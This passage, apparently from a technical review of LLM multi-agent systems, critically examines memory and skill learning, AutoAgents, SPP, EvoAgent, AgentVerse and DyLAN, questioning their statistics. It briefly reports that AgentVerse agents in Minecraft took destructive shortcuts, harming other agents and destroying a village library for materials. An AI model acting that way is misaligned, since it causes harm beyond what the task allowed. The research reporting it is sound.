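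The tests used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.5 model. On OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions about US Treasury bulletins, exact-match accuracy rose from 60.6% to 67.9% after the researchers merged the skills from several runs. Single runs reached 63.4% to 65.8%. One skill made the agent double-check any number it took from a table, because it had been reading neighbouring cells by mistake. On SealQA, where searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.7%. The main skill was to try other readings of the question's terms and consult several sources before answering. The same skill, unedited, raised accuracy on another search benchmark, BrowseComp, from 43.5% to 48.8%, a gain of about 7 questions out of 128.

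BrowseComp is the cleanest of these tests because the skill came from different questions, but a difference of 7 questions could easily be due to chance. Alzubi and colleagues ran each configuration once. On OfficeQA, they chose between versions with only 17 validation examples, so one lucky answer could decide which skill was kept. The OfficeQA scores may also include some questions that the system had learned from. The 60.6% and the 63.4% from the smallest training set correspond to 149 and 156 of all 246 questions, but no whole number of correct answers gives either percentage on the 217 questions left after removing 12 for training and 17 for validation.

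### G-Memory: lessons for each member of a team

Guo and colleagues criticised early methods for adjusting each agent in isolation. *G-Memory* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a memory shared by the whole team. It has three connected layers: the messages that agents exchanged on each past task, a network of past tasks marked as resolved or failed, and general insights, each linked to the tasks that support it.

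For a new task, G-Memory finds the one or two most similar past tasks and adds their neighbours in the network. It collects the insights attached to these tasks, and a model trims the most relevant old conversations to their important exchanges. Each agent then receives the parts that suit its role. After the run, G-Memory stores the new conversation, links the new task to the past tasks that helped, and writes a new insight.

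In one household task, a team of agents had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. G-Memory retrieved the record of an earlier task, putting a clean egg in a microwave, in which one agent tried to put the egg in before washing it and another agent stepped in. A memory that kept only final answers would not have included that exchange.

Adding G-Memory to three existing multi-agent frameworks running GPT-4o-mini raised their average scores over five benchmarks from 48.27 to 57.18, from 43.12 to 50.88 and from 42.01 to 51.95. However, a simpler memory adapted from Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, gave more than half as much improvement in each framework. Another memory, which stored only the results of past tasks, lowered one team's score on the household game ALFWorld by 10.45 points.

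One team's ALFWorld score fell by 7.71 points when it retrieved five similar tasks instead of one or two, so more memory was not always better. Zhang, Fu and colleagues also tested old conversations and insights separately, using a 14-billion-parameter model. On a set of planning games, old conversations alone scored 54.46 and insights alone 50.00. On fact-checking, insights scored higher, at 68.77 against 63.27. Using both scored highest on both tasks, which is a reason to keep raw logs as well as lessons.

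### How agents copy stored errors

Stored experience helps only if it is correct. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that retrieve their own past runs as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. An agent that retrieves an incorrect run therefore tends to repeat the mistake, and if the program saves the new run too, the mistake spreads.

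One experiment tested this with a driving agent that plans a car's path. Replacing the agent's stored paths with correct ones, while keeping the same retrieved examples, immediately improved performance. When the memory accepted every run, the gap between the two versions then widened over time, as one would expect if errors were compounding.

The researchers compared four rules for adding runs to memory, in three agents running GPT-4o-mini. The figures are percentages of successful tasks.

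| Rule for adding runs | Querying health records | Planning a car's path | Identifying network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the starting examples | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add every run | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Add runs that an LLM judge approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Add runs that match the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Adding everything was worse than adding nothing for the first two agents. Checking against the correct answer worked best in every case, but a deployed system rarely has the correct answer, so that row shows what a near-perfect check could achieve. The LLM judge is more realistic. It helped a great deal with health records, but the driving agent did worse with it than with nothing added.

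Whether deleting stored runs helps also depends on how results are checked. Xiong and colleagues removed any run that had led to poor results after at least five uses. When they checked results against the correct answers, scores rose from 38.89% to 42.65% on health records and from 63.33% to 67.67% on network attacks, with a small gain on driving. When the LLM judge checked the results, the network score fell from 60.67% to 53.08% and the driving score also fell. Removing runs that the agent rarely retrieved was safer. It shrank the memory by more than half and usually lowered scores by less than 2 points under either check.

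### Rewriting lessons over and over

Memories can get worse even when a model learns from correct solutions, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They took 19 grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI family that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, and had a model update a set of lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19. When a model instead wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, GPT-5.4 still solved all 19.

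The fall from 100% overstates the damage, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model was known to solve. In a fairer repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy still fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

To find the cause, the researchers restricted what the model could do when it updated the memory.

| What happens at each update | Accuracy (%) |
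|---|---|
| The model can rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| It only adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| It adds and deletes lessons but can't edit them | 64.0 |
| It only adds lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| It writes no lessons, and the program keeps the raw logs | 76.6 |

Rewriting causes much of the harm, and old lessons also distort new ones when the model can see them. In another test, deleting one stored workflow raised an agent's success on a simulated shopping site, because the workflow had kept it clicking through result pages when it should have bought something. Stronger models have the same problem. Four models that managed their own memory all improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 went from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps.

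The raw logs that performed well for Zhang, Lin and colleagues were correct or came from solved problems, so the result does not contradict the finding that agents copy errors from stored runs. Raw logs preserve any mistakes they contain. They also keep growing, so a system that runs for months will need some way to condense them.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistake can survive after someone deletes the lesson that contained it. The lesson leads the agent into a bad run, the program saves the run, and a model later reads that run and writes the same lesson again. The evidence for this cycle is only suggestive, because it is a correlation between old and new lessons. They propose storing the logs and outcomes, then writing fresh guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards.

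On held-out tasks from three benchmarks with three models, this method averaged 59.9%, against 53.5% for stored logs alone, 49.0% for stored lessons alone and 49.3% for both. In a direct comparison, keeping the guidance for later tasks lowered scores in all four settings, by amounts ranging from 3.3 points with a stronger model on ALFWorld to 28 points with a weaker one. Errors can still carry over when the guidance is discarded, because a bad run can mislead the model that writes the next guidance.

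### Checking each update

*When Should Agents Remember?* proposes testing each new lesson before storing it. The agent tries the lesson on tasks where it should help, on tasks just outside its scope and on older tasks, and stores it only if the results support it. This is slow because the agent has to run many extra tasks for every update.

*EvoGuard* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often updates need checking. A small model rewrote an ALFWorld skill 1,137 times, each time after a single run. Of these rewrites, 50.0% scored higher than the version they replaced and 42.2% scored lower. Many of the losses were small, so accepting every update was about neutral at each step, but 7.7% of the rewrites lowered the success rate by at least 10 points.

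EvoGuard does the resource-intensive testing once, before deployment. It scores a large pool of skills on test tasks, then trains a small selector to predict which of two skills is better from their text alone. With agents built on two small models, ALFWorld success averaged 36.7% without skills, 45.5% when the system accepted every update and 56.5% with the selector. An untrained LLM judge also scored about 45.5%. The selector can't help when none of the written skills are useful for a task, though. On tasks that involve heating an object, a larger model succeeded 50.7% of the time without a skill and 33.3% with the skills that EvoGuard chose.

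## Writing a team of experts before the work starts

Lessons from past logs help only when a new task resembles an old one, but a system that creates agents can write specialist agents for a new kind of task. In the simplest arrangement, a model writes the whole team before the work starts.

*AutoAgents* (2023) is an early and widely cited system of this kind. Chen, Dong and colleagues designed it to avoid the hand-written roles of systems such as MetaGPT and CAMEL, which suit only the tasks their developers had in mind. A drafting stage produces a team and a plan, and an execution stage carries out the plan.

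### How AutoAgents drafts a team

Three agents with hand-written prompts run the drafting stage. The Planner reads the task and drafts a team of experts and a numbered plan. The Agent Observer criticises the team, and the Plan Observer criticises the plan.

The Planner defines each new agent by four parts, $A = \{P, D, T, S\}$. The table shows what it might write for the Einstein question.

| Part | Purpose | Invented example |
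|---|---|---|
| Prompt ($P$) | Gives the agent its identity, goal and constraints | You are a researcher of academic biographies. Your goal is to find who studied where. Report only what a source states. |
| Description ($D$) | Sets out the agent's expertise, for use in planning and checking | Knows how universities award degrees and how biographies record them |
| Toolset ($T$) | Lists the tools the agent may use | Web search |
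| Suggestions ($S$) | Advises on how to do this task | List every degree with its university before answering |

The Planner chooses tools from a fixed list and can't invent new ones. It gives each agent only some of them, because Chen and colleagues expected that having too many would confuse the agent's decisions. It must not create two experts with the same function, and must always add a "language expert" that writes the final answer from the earlier results.

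The plan lists the experts responsible for each step and the output they should produce, which has to match the input the next step needs. A rule like this might have prevented the Einstein team's mistake, in which the researcher passed along the name of a university without saying which degree it had awarded.

The Agent Observer checks that every agent has all its parts, that the agents suit the task, and that no role is missing or redundant. The Plan Observer checks that every step has an agent and that the steps together complete the task. The Planner then revises its draft, and the cycle repeats until the observers have no more suggestions or three rounds have passed.

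Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the observers with a request to write Tetris in Python. Without them, the Planner proposed only programmers, but with them it added experts in game design, interface design and testing. The second team looks more like a real development team, but the example compares only the lists of roles, not the games the teams would have produced.

The released code for LinkSoul's *AutoAgents* (2023) initially listed only search tools, so its experts differed mainly in their text. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) keeps the format. Its prompt for writing agents specifies a role, a statement of expertise, up to three tools and three to five suggestions. Unlike in AutoAgents, the suggestions are meant to apply to more than one query, so that the system can reuse the agent.

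### How the team carries out the plan

In the execution stage, another hand-written agent, the Action Observer, manages the team. It assigns each step to one or more experts, checks the results and can adjust the plan. An expert working alone plans, acts and revises its own output, which Chen and colleagues call self-refinement. In collaborative refinement, several experts take turns in a fixed order and see what the others have written. Either process can run for up to five rounds.

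The system also keeps three kinds of memory, since the whole history would eventually exceed the model's context window. Short-term memory holds the work on the current step. Long-term memory holds the results of all finished steps. Dynamic memory holds what the Action Observer selects from long-term memory for the next step.

One of the published runs shows how dynamic memory works. The task was to write a story about the film *How to Train Your Dragon* that included the answers to five trivia questions. The Planner created four historian agents, for sport, mountaineering, film and exploration, and a "Story Weaver". The historians worked out the answers, and the Action Observer passed the Story Weaver a list of the answers instead of the historians' full output.

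Another run suggests that later agents may add little. For a story about *The Lion King*, a "Historical Facts Expert" answered all five questions in one go, and a "Storytelling Expert" wrote the story. The Language Expert then reviewed the story, found nothing to change and copied it out, and did the same in the final step. Every fact came from the first agent. If this run is typical, the team may help mostly because the model doesn't have to recall facts and write at the same time, which wouldn't require an expert on any particular subject.

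The Action Observer can adjust the plan, but the procedure has no step for recruiting another expert once execution begins. AgentVerse can recruit one between rounds.

### One model playing every expert

Solo Performance Prompting (SPP), the method that came closest to AutoAgents in Chen and colleagues' tests, uses only one agent. *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) introduced SPP, which has a single model write out a whole discussion among experts in one response. The prompt tells the model to do the following:

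1. List the participants the task needs. One is always "AI Assistant", the leader. The others might be a film expert or, for a text aimed at children, a ten-year-old child.
2. Have the participants share what they know about the task.
3. Have the leader draft an answer, collect criticism from the others and revise until everyone is satisfied.

The prompt also includes two worked examples, one of an arithmetic puzzle and one of a poem about quantum computers. The prompt stays the same for every task, so the user never has to choose the experts.

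Wang and colleagues invented the trivia-writing test that Chen and colleagues later used. The model has to write a coherent story on a set topic and include the answers to five or ten trivia questions. The test has 100 stories with five questions and 100 with ten. The score is the percentage of correct answers that a program finds in the stories, so the quality of the writing doesn't count. The questions are hard because Wang and colleagues kept only those that a smaller model had got wrong.

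With GPT-4, SPP scored 79.9% on the five-question stories, against 74.6% for plain prompting, which gives the model only the task. On logic puzzles it scored 68.3%, against 57.7% for plain prompting and 65.8% for chain-of-thought prompting. SPP did not help the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B, and Llama-2-13B often stopped after listing the participants.

### Tests of AutoAgents

Chen and colleagues tested AutoAgents with GPT-4 on 80 open-ended questions and on trivia writing. On the questions, its answers beat plain GPT-4's in 76.3% of comparisons judged by a GPT-4-based method and in 62.5% (50 of 80) judged by human volunteers. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would come up about one time in 30, so they probably did prefer AutoAgents' answers.

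The gap between the two judges is a reason to trust the higher figure less. A model judge may reward length more than people do. The scoring criteria include level of detail, and the team's text is much longer than GPT-4's in the sample answers about vaccines.

The trivia results, in percent, were as follows.

| Method | Five questions per story | Ten questions per story |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 74.6 | 77.0 |
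| Chain-of-thought prompting | 67.1 | 68.5 |
| SPP with a written profile for each expert | 79.1 | 83.0 |
| SPP | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| AutoAgents | 82.0 | 85.3 |

AutoAgents leads SPP by 2.1 points on the shorter stories (10 or 11 answers out of 500) and by 0.6 points on the longer ones (6 out of 1,000). IJCAI, an AI conference, published a revised version of Chen, Dong and colleagues' *AutoAgents* in 2024, which gives a score of 85.9 instead of 85.3 for the ten-question stories.

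Chen and colleagues also seem to have copied the scores for the other methods. All eight match Wang and colleagues' published scores to the decimal, and those are averages of two runs, one with a general instruction before the prompt and one without. Wang and colleagues used a March 2023 version of Microsoft's GPT-4 service, whereas AutoAgents ran on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. That difference could explain some or all of a 2-point lead. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *XAgents*, reported exactly the same scores for AutoAgents and SPP on this test, so theirs don't look like an independent check.

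Another problem is that AutoAgents makes more calls to the model than the single-agent methods it was compared with. Plain prompting and SPP each take one call. In the *Lion King* run, AutoAgents needed a draft from the Planner, a response from each observer, and then four steps that each involved the Action Observer and an expert. If each of these took one call, the run needed at least 11. Chen and colleagues didn't give the single-agent methods a matching number of calls, so their test can't separate the effect of using a team from the effect of using more computation.

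In the 2023 version of the AutoAgents paper, Chen and colleagues claim that their results tables show AutoAgents beating AgentVerse, but neither table includes AgentVerse. The conference version adds AgentVerse to the open-ended questions but not to the trivia table. On the open-ended questions, the model judge preferred AutoAgents to AgentVerse in 91.3% of comparisons, and people preferred it in 77.5%. However, Chen and colleagues ran AgentVerse with its brainstorming settings, changing the model to GPT-4, and then attributed its weak results partly to its need for task-specific adaptation. AgentVerse might have done better with settings designed for open-ended questions.

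### What the ablation measured

The ablation removed one part of AutoAgents at a time and tested each version on 20 of the five-question stories, for a total of 100 answers.

| Version | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90 |
| Without dynamic memory | 89 |
| Without collaborative refinement | 88 |
| Without self-refinement | 87 |
| Without the observers | 87 |

Chen and colleagues report a "marked 3% reduction" when the observers are removed and treat it as proof that the observers are important. The reduction amounts to three answers, and one badly planned story could cause it, since each story contains five questions. The ranking of the versions is no more reliable, because versions next to each other in it differ by at most one answer.

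The table also compares these scores with 74.6 for plain prompting, which gives the full system an apparent gain of 20.6%. The 74.6 repeats the score from all 100 stories. A single run on 100 answers would give a whole number, so neither 74.6 nor the 84.4 listed for SPP can come from one.

The 20 stories were probably easier than average. AutoAgents answered 90 of their 100 questions correctly but only 82.0% across the full set, which implies 80% on the other 80 stories if both figures came from the same run. Plain GPT-4 would probably also have scored above 74.6% on these 20.

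The ablation also doesn't test the system's central idea, that tailoring the team to the task helps, because every version had experts written for the task. Comparing against a fixed team of general-purpose agents, with the same plan and the same number of calls, would have tested this.

### EvoAgent: growing a team from one agent

In *EvoAgent*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2025) objected that AutoAgents and AgentVerse still depend on a procedure that people designed. EvoAgent starts from any existing agent and builds a team around it. It takes its terms from evolutionary algorithms, which alter candidates (mutation), combine them (crossover) and keep the best (selection).

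1. The initial agent answers the task.
2. A model reads this answer and the descriptions of any experts so far, then writes a description of a new one. Its instructions are to improve on the earlier experts' skills, which Yuan and colleagues call crossover, and to make the new expert distinct from them, which they call mutation.
3. A model reads the description and decides whether to keep the expert. It discards duplicates and experts that seem unlikely to help.
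4. The new expert answers the task, and a model uses its answer to revise the current one. The prompt warns that the new answer may be wrong.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. Most tests used three rounds with one new expert in each. In one example, a user wanted a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for under $1,400, with accommodation that allowed pets. The initial agent's plan left out the flight and chose the wrong kind of room. EvoAgent created an accommodation expert, which found a pet-friendly apartment, and a transport expert, which added a flight. EvoAgent also rejected a "Hotel Agent" as a duplicate.

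The comparison with evolution is loose. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, candidates survive because they score well. *OptiMAS* (2026) calls EvoAgent's selection "quality-based", but the model judges an expert's quality from its description, before the expert has done any work. *EvoMAS* instead uses feedback from running each team to produce the next one.

In an ablation on travel planning, this check made no difference to the scores in the usual set-up, where the system adds one new expert per round. With two or three new experts per round, it raised the share of common-sense rules that the plans followed from about 63% to 67%. Without it, the system sometimes added an unsuitable expert, such as a nutritionist that wrote so much about meals that the plan no longer fitted in the model's context window.

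Yuan and colleagues also tested AutoAgents, AgentVerse and SPP on the five-question trivia stories with several models. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Plain prompting | SPP | AgentVerse | AutoAgents | EvoAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 28.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 49.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2 | 54.4 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.4 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 74.5 |
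| GPT-4 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 84.4 |

AutoAgents helped the two stronger models, made little difference with GPT-3.5, and scored 10 points below plain prompting with Llama-2-13B. Chen and colleagues had warned that their system adapts poorly to weaker models. On trivia, AutoAgents led AgentVerse by 4 points with GPT-4 and by 6 with Llama-2-13B, but the two were within a point of each other with GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B. On other tasks with GPT-3.5, AutoAgents raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 48% to 68% but lowered the score on a word-guessing game from 76.3% to 52.2%.

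Yuan and colleagues also measured running times, though only with Llama-3.1-70B. The trivia test took 441 seconds with plain prompting, 1,304 with AutoAgents and 1,210 with EvoAgent. Self-Refine, in which one agent repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer, took 1,098 seconds and scored 60.8. EvoAgent scored almost 14 points more in about the same time, which is decent evidence that new experts can add something that extra rounds of self-criticism don't. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Yuan and colleagues built EvoAgent and may have set it up more carefully than the other methods. A single agent might also use the extra time better in some other way.

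The travel-planning tests included closer comparisons. The table gives the percentages of common-sense rules and explicit user requirements that the plans satisfied, averaged over GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro.

| Method | Common-sense rules | User requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent alone | 59.5 | 13.7 |
| Initial agent chooses among three of its own plans | 61.4 | 10.7 |
| Initial agent rewrites its own prompt three times | 63.0 | 13.8 |
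| EvoAgent, three new experts | 68.9 | 14.0 |

The experts helped the plans follow common sense but made almost no difference to how well they met the user's requirements. With GPT-4, the share of plans that passed every check rose from 2.2% to 7.2%, or from 4 to 13 out of 180.

### Whether expert roles improve answers

All these systems assume that a model answers better when its prompt makes it a particular expert. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing SPP's tailored participants with a single fixed one called "Expert". In their main result, the tailored participants scored higher, with 79.9 against 72.9 on five-question stories and 84.7 against 75.9 on ten-question stories.

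However, these averages include runs with a general instruction, "You are an AI assistant that helps people find information", placed before the prompt. In those runs, the version with the fixed expert stopped before writing a story in 18 of 100 cases with five questions and 16 of 100 with ten. Without that instruction, this almost never happened, and the results were quite different.

| Method, without the general instruction | Five questions per story | Ten questions per story |
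|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 73.6 | 76.8 |
| Discussion with a fixed "Expert" | 79.6 | 81.3 |
| Discussion with tailored experts (SPP) | 79.8 | 84.2 |
| Discussion with tailored experts and written profiles | 78.3 | 83.8 |

Using a generic expert produced 6.0 of the 6.2 points that SPP gained over plain prompting on the shorter stories, and 4.5 of the 7.4 points on the longer ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from drafting, criticising and revising, or from the worked examples in the prompt, rather than from naming the right specialists. The remaining 2.9 points on the longer stories may be a real effect of tailoring the experts, since those stories cover more subjects, but Wang and colleagues ran this comparison only once.

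Detailed profiles didn't help either. Much of the work of AutoAgents' Planner is writing descriptions, goals and constraints, but in Wang and colleagues' test a short name such as "Film Expert" worked at least as well. They concluded that it was still unclear how much a persona improves a model's knowledge of a subject.

A role prompt probably adds little knowledge, because it doesn't change the model's weights. It can only change which parts of the model's existing knowledge appear in the answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their experts differ mainly in prompts and tools, and they suggest giving future agents more specialised knowledge. An expert with its own database or search tool can access information that the other agents can't, whatever its title.

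Persona prompts improve tone, formatting and readability but reduce factual accuracy, according to research reported by Search Engine Journal, a trade publication. Models that training had made better at following instructions gained the most in tone and safety but also lost the most accuracy. By that account, AutoAgents' Storytelling Expert is a better use of a persona prompt than its Historical Facts Expert, although the trivia test scores only the facts in the story.

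## Changing the team while the work is under way

*AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system that can change its team between rounds, unlike AutoAgents, which a different group developed. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

### The four stages of a round

AgentVerse works towards a goal $g$ in repeated rounds, each with four stages.

1. **Recruitment.** An agent called the recruiter, $M_r$, reads the goal and writes a short description of each expert the task needs. Each description goes into the prompt of a separate agent, and together these agents form the team, $\mathcal{M} = M_r(g)$.
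2. **Decision.** The experts discuss the task and settle on a joint decision $A$.
3. **Action.** The agents carry out $A$, for example by running code or searching the web. This moves the task from state $s_{\text{old}}$ to state $s_{\text{new}}$.
4. **Evaluation.** An evaluator, which can be a person or another agent, compares the new state with the goal and writes feedback, $r = \mathcal{R}(s_{\text{new}}, g)$.

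If the work falls short of the goal, the recruiter receives the feedback and writes a list of experts for the next round. The recruitment formula omits the feedback, but the method as described amounts to $M_r(g, r)$ from the second round on. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) object in *Evolving Agent Teams* that this regenerates the group from scratch each time without preserving the overall context.

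The recruiter decides who the experts are, but Chen, Su and colleagues set the number of experts by hand. They used four for conversation, writing and programming, two for mathematics, and two or three for tasks that need tools.

The experts can reach a decision in two ways. In the horizontal structure, every expert $m_i$ contributes a decision $a_{m_i}$, and a function $f$ combines them, for example by summarising:

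$$A = f(\{a_{m_i}\}_i)$$

This suits consulting and tool tasks, in which each expert can take a different part. In the vertical structure, one agent, the solver, proposes an answer $a_0^*$ and the others review it. The solver revises until the reviewers agree or the rounds run out, and the answer after $k$ revisions is the decision, $A = a_k^*$. The vertical structure suits mathematics and programming, which need a single answer.

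In one of the tool tasks, the user asked about the 24-point game, in which players combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The agents had to explain the rules, write and test a program that solves the game, and find similar games. They divided the work, but in the first round the agent named Charlie overlooked the search for similar games. The evaluator noticed the omission, and the agents corrected it in the next round. The final answer covered the rules, the tested code and two similar games, Make a Number and Math Safe. A single ReAct agent given the same request left out the similar games. Chen, Su and colleagues credit the correction to the evaluator's feedback and do not mention any change of membership, so the example supports checking the work more than it supports changing the team.

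### Results on the benchmarks

Chen, Su and colleagues compared three settings. CoT is one agent with chain-of-thought prompting. Solo is AgentVerse with its recruitment, action and evaluation stages intact but only one agent in the decision stage. Group is the same, but with several agents in that stage. All scores are percentages.

| Task and measure | GPT-3.5 CoT | GPT-3.5 Solo | GPT-3.5 Group | GPT-4 CoT | GPT-4 Solo | GPT-4 Group |
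|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation: replies that beat a human's, as judged by GPT-4 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Writing: share of 20 required concepts used | 76.6 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| School mathematics (MGSM): correct answers | 80.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Logic puzzles: correct answers | not reported | not reported | not reported | 59.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
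| Programming (HumanEval): programs that pass the tests | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the three GPT-4 scores correspond to 137, 143 and 146 solved problems. The total gain is nine problems, and six of those came before a second agent joined the decision. The remaining gain of three is too small to rule out chance.

The six extra problems solved with GPT-4 may be due to testing. Chen, Su and colleagues added an agent to the action stage that writes unit tests (short programs that check the code), and the evaluator received the results. They describe this addition only for GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, moving from CoT to Solo gained one problem. But GPT-4 might also make better use of feedback, so the cause is unclear from this comparison.

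The largest gain in the table, 17 points for GPT-3.5 on writing, has a similar explanation. After each attempt, the system checked which required concepts were missing and gave the evaluator the list. The score counts the same concepts, so a single agent with a checklist and another try could produce most of the gain.

On mathematics, the group was no better than one agent. GPT-4 scored 95.2 with CoT, 96.0 in Solo and 95.2 in Group, a difference of at most two problems on the 250-problem English part of MGSM. GPT-3.5 groups scored below Solo on both mathematics and writing, two of the three general tasks that Chen, Su and colleagues ran with that model. They traced about 10% of the MGSM errors to a pattern in which one agent starts with the right answer and then accepts another's wrong criticism. If that figure refers to the GPT-3.5 group's 48 errors, it covers about five problems, which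 could account for the group's entire four-problem gap behind Solo. Chen, Su and colleagues did not see this pattern with GPT-4.

They limited mathematics teams to two agents for the same reason, having found that more reviewers made a false criticism more likely. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly reports that performance rises as agents join, then falls past an optimum. *POIROT* (2026) found a related effect when agents work out which of them caused a team's failure. Having each agent assess itself raised accuracy by 8.6 points on average, but sharing those assessments among the agents then lowered it by 12.9 points, so discussion can spread errors as well as correct them.

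Two other groups ran AgentVerse. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested it with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*. It scored 75.0, against 73.2 for a single call to the model. That is close to the original result, but AgentVerse needed 22.5 calls per problem to solve three more problems than the single call did.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested AgentVerse with a later GPT-4 model in *Adaptive In-conversation Team Building for Language Model Agents* and got mixed results. On 196 competition mathematics problems from MATH, AgentVerse raised accuracy from the plain model's 51.53% to 69.38%. On HumanEval, it lowered accuracy from 84.76% to 42.68%. They don't explain the drop, but one this large probably comes from a fault in the set-up, such as answers in a format the tests couldn't run. A fixed pair of agents, one writing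 code and the other running it, beat AgentVerse on both sets, with 74.49% on MATH and 93.90% on HumanEval.

### Ten tool tasks

In AgentVerse, Chen, Su and colleagues tested a group of GPT-4 agents and a single ReAct agent on ten requests they had written themselves, each needing at least two tools. The group completed nine and the ReAct agent completed three. In six of its seven failures, the ReAct agent stopped early with part of the request unanswered.

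An evaluator that compares the answer with the request catches this kind of failure. The ReAct agent had no evaluator, and the test had no Solo setting. A single agent that received a list of the missing parts might have closed much of the gap, so we can't tell from this result how much the extra agents contributed.

The marking was also generous in places. One user asked for beginners' home projects with a step-by-step guide to each. The group said it had provided detailed guides but gave none. Another user wanted to compare cars from Tesla, Ford and Toyota, and the group's answer omits the Tesla's price and the driving range of all three. Both answers must be among the nine successes, because the group clearly failed only on a request for the month's bestselling books. Stricter marking would still leave the group well ahead, since the ReAct agent covered only the Tesla in the car comparison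 and gave no materials list for the home projects.

Chen, Su and colleagues also argue that benchmark scores miss some benefits of a group. When asked about building a hydrogen storage station in Ohio, a Solo agent advised finding "an optimal location", while the group advised testing the soil to make sure the tanks would be stable. In another example, the group's calculator program had coloured buttons, keyboard input and better error messages than the Solo version. But the group's program was less secure, even though the group included a software tester. It passes whatever is in the input box straight to Python's `eval` function, which can run arbitrary code, whereas the Solo program restricts what `eval` can reach.

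### The missing test of recruitment

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of changing the team. Solo adds recruitment, action and evaluation to CoT all at once, and Group then adds more agents to the decision. Measuring the effect of re-recruitment would require comparing a version of AgentVerse that recruits again with one that keeps its original team and gives it the evaluator's feedback directly. The paper's appendices contain no such ablation, and Chen, Su and colleagues don't report how often the recruiter changed a team.

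The published recruiter prompts for conversation, writing, mathematics and programming have slots for the task and the number of experts, but none for feedback. If the experiments used these prompts as printed, the recruiter had the same information in the second round as in the first, and any change in the team came from random variation in the model's output.

In the same four tasks, only the reviewers' prompts have a place for an expert description. The solver's prompt contains only the task, the solver's previous answer and the criticisms. A Solo agent in the solver's position would not see what the recruiter wrote, so the gains from CoT to Solo probably come from checking and retrying. In the ten tool tasks, the recruiter's prompt does include the evaluator's suggestions, but those tasks have no Solo setting.

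A recruiter could also learn from its choices, but the one in AgentVerse does not. Puppeteer, a later system by some of the same researchers, trains an orchestrator to choose among agents.

### Behaviour in Minecraft

Chen, Su and colleagues also had agents cooperate in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things from them. The agents had to make items such as paper, paintings and bookshelves. Chen, Su and colleagues sorted what they saw into three kinds of behaviour, with names borrowed from research on human groups:

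- Volunteer behaviour is help that the plan did not require. For example, Alice proposed to gather sugar cane for paper while Bob waited, and Bob suggested that both of them gather it. Another time, two agents that had finished their own jobs offered to help a third collect leather.
- Conformity behaviour is a return to the shared goal after criticism. Charlie began making items unrelated to the task, the other two agents objected, and Charlie went back to gathering leather.
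- Destructive behaviour is a harmful shortcut. Some agents harmed other agents or destroyed a village library to get materials without gathering them.

Chen, Su and colleagues give examples of these behaviors but no counts, so readers can't tell whether agents took harmful shortcuts once or in every tenth game. The behaviors' names describe what the agents did and are not evidence of humanlike motives. The game also provides no evidence about recruitment, because the researchers skipped that stage and gave every agent the same role, "an experienced Minecraft player".

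### Removing members during a run

Later researchers tested changes in team membership more directly. The simplest change is to drop an agent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built the Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network (DyLAN), in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Partway through, another model ranks the answers, and only the agents that gave the best ones continue.

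| Version, with GPT-3.5 | MATH accuracy (%) | Calls per MATH question | MMLU accuracy (%) | Calls per MMLU question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyLAN | 35.7 | 7.15 | 70.5 | 4.39 |
| DyLAN without dropping agents | 33.8 | 8.20 | 69.9 | 7.05 |

The 1.9-point difference on MATH, a test of 5,000 questions, is at the edge of what chance could produce. The 0.6-point difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is well within chance. Dropping agents clearly saved calls, though. All the agents had the same prompt on MATH, so the ranking there removed weak answers, not unsuitable specialists.

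DyLAN also has a way of choosing the team after a trial run. In the trial, each agent rates the answers it receives from the previous step. The system then works backwards from the final step to estimate how much each agent contributed:

$$I_{t-1,i} = \sum_j I_{t,j}\, w_{t-1,i,j}$$

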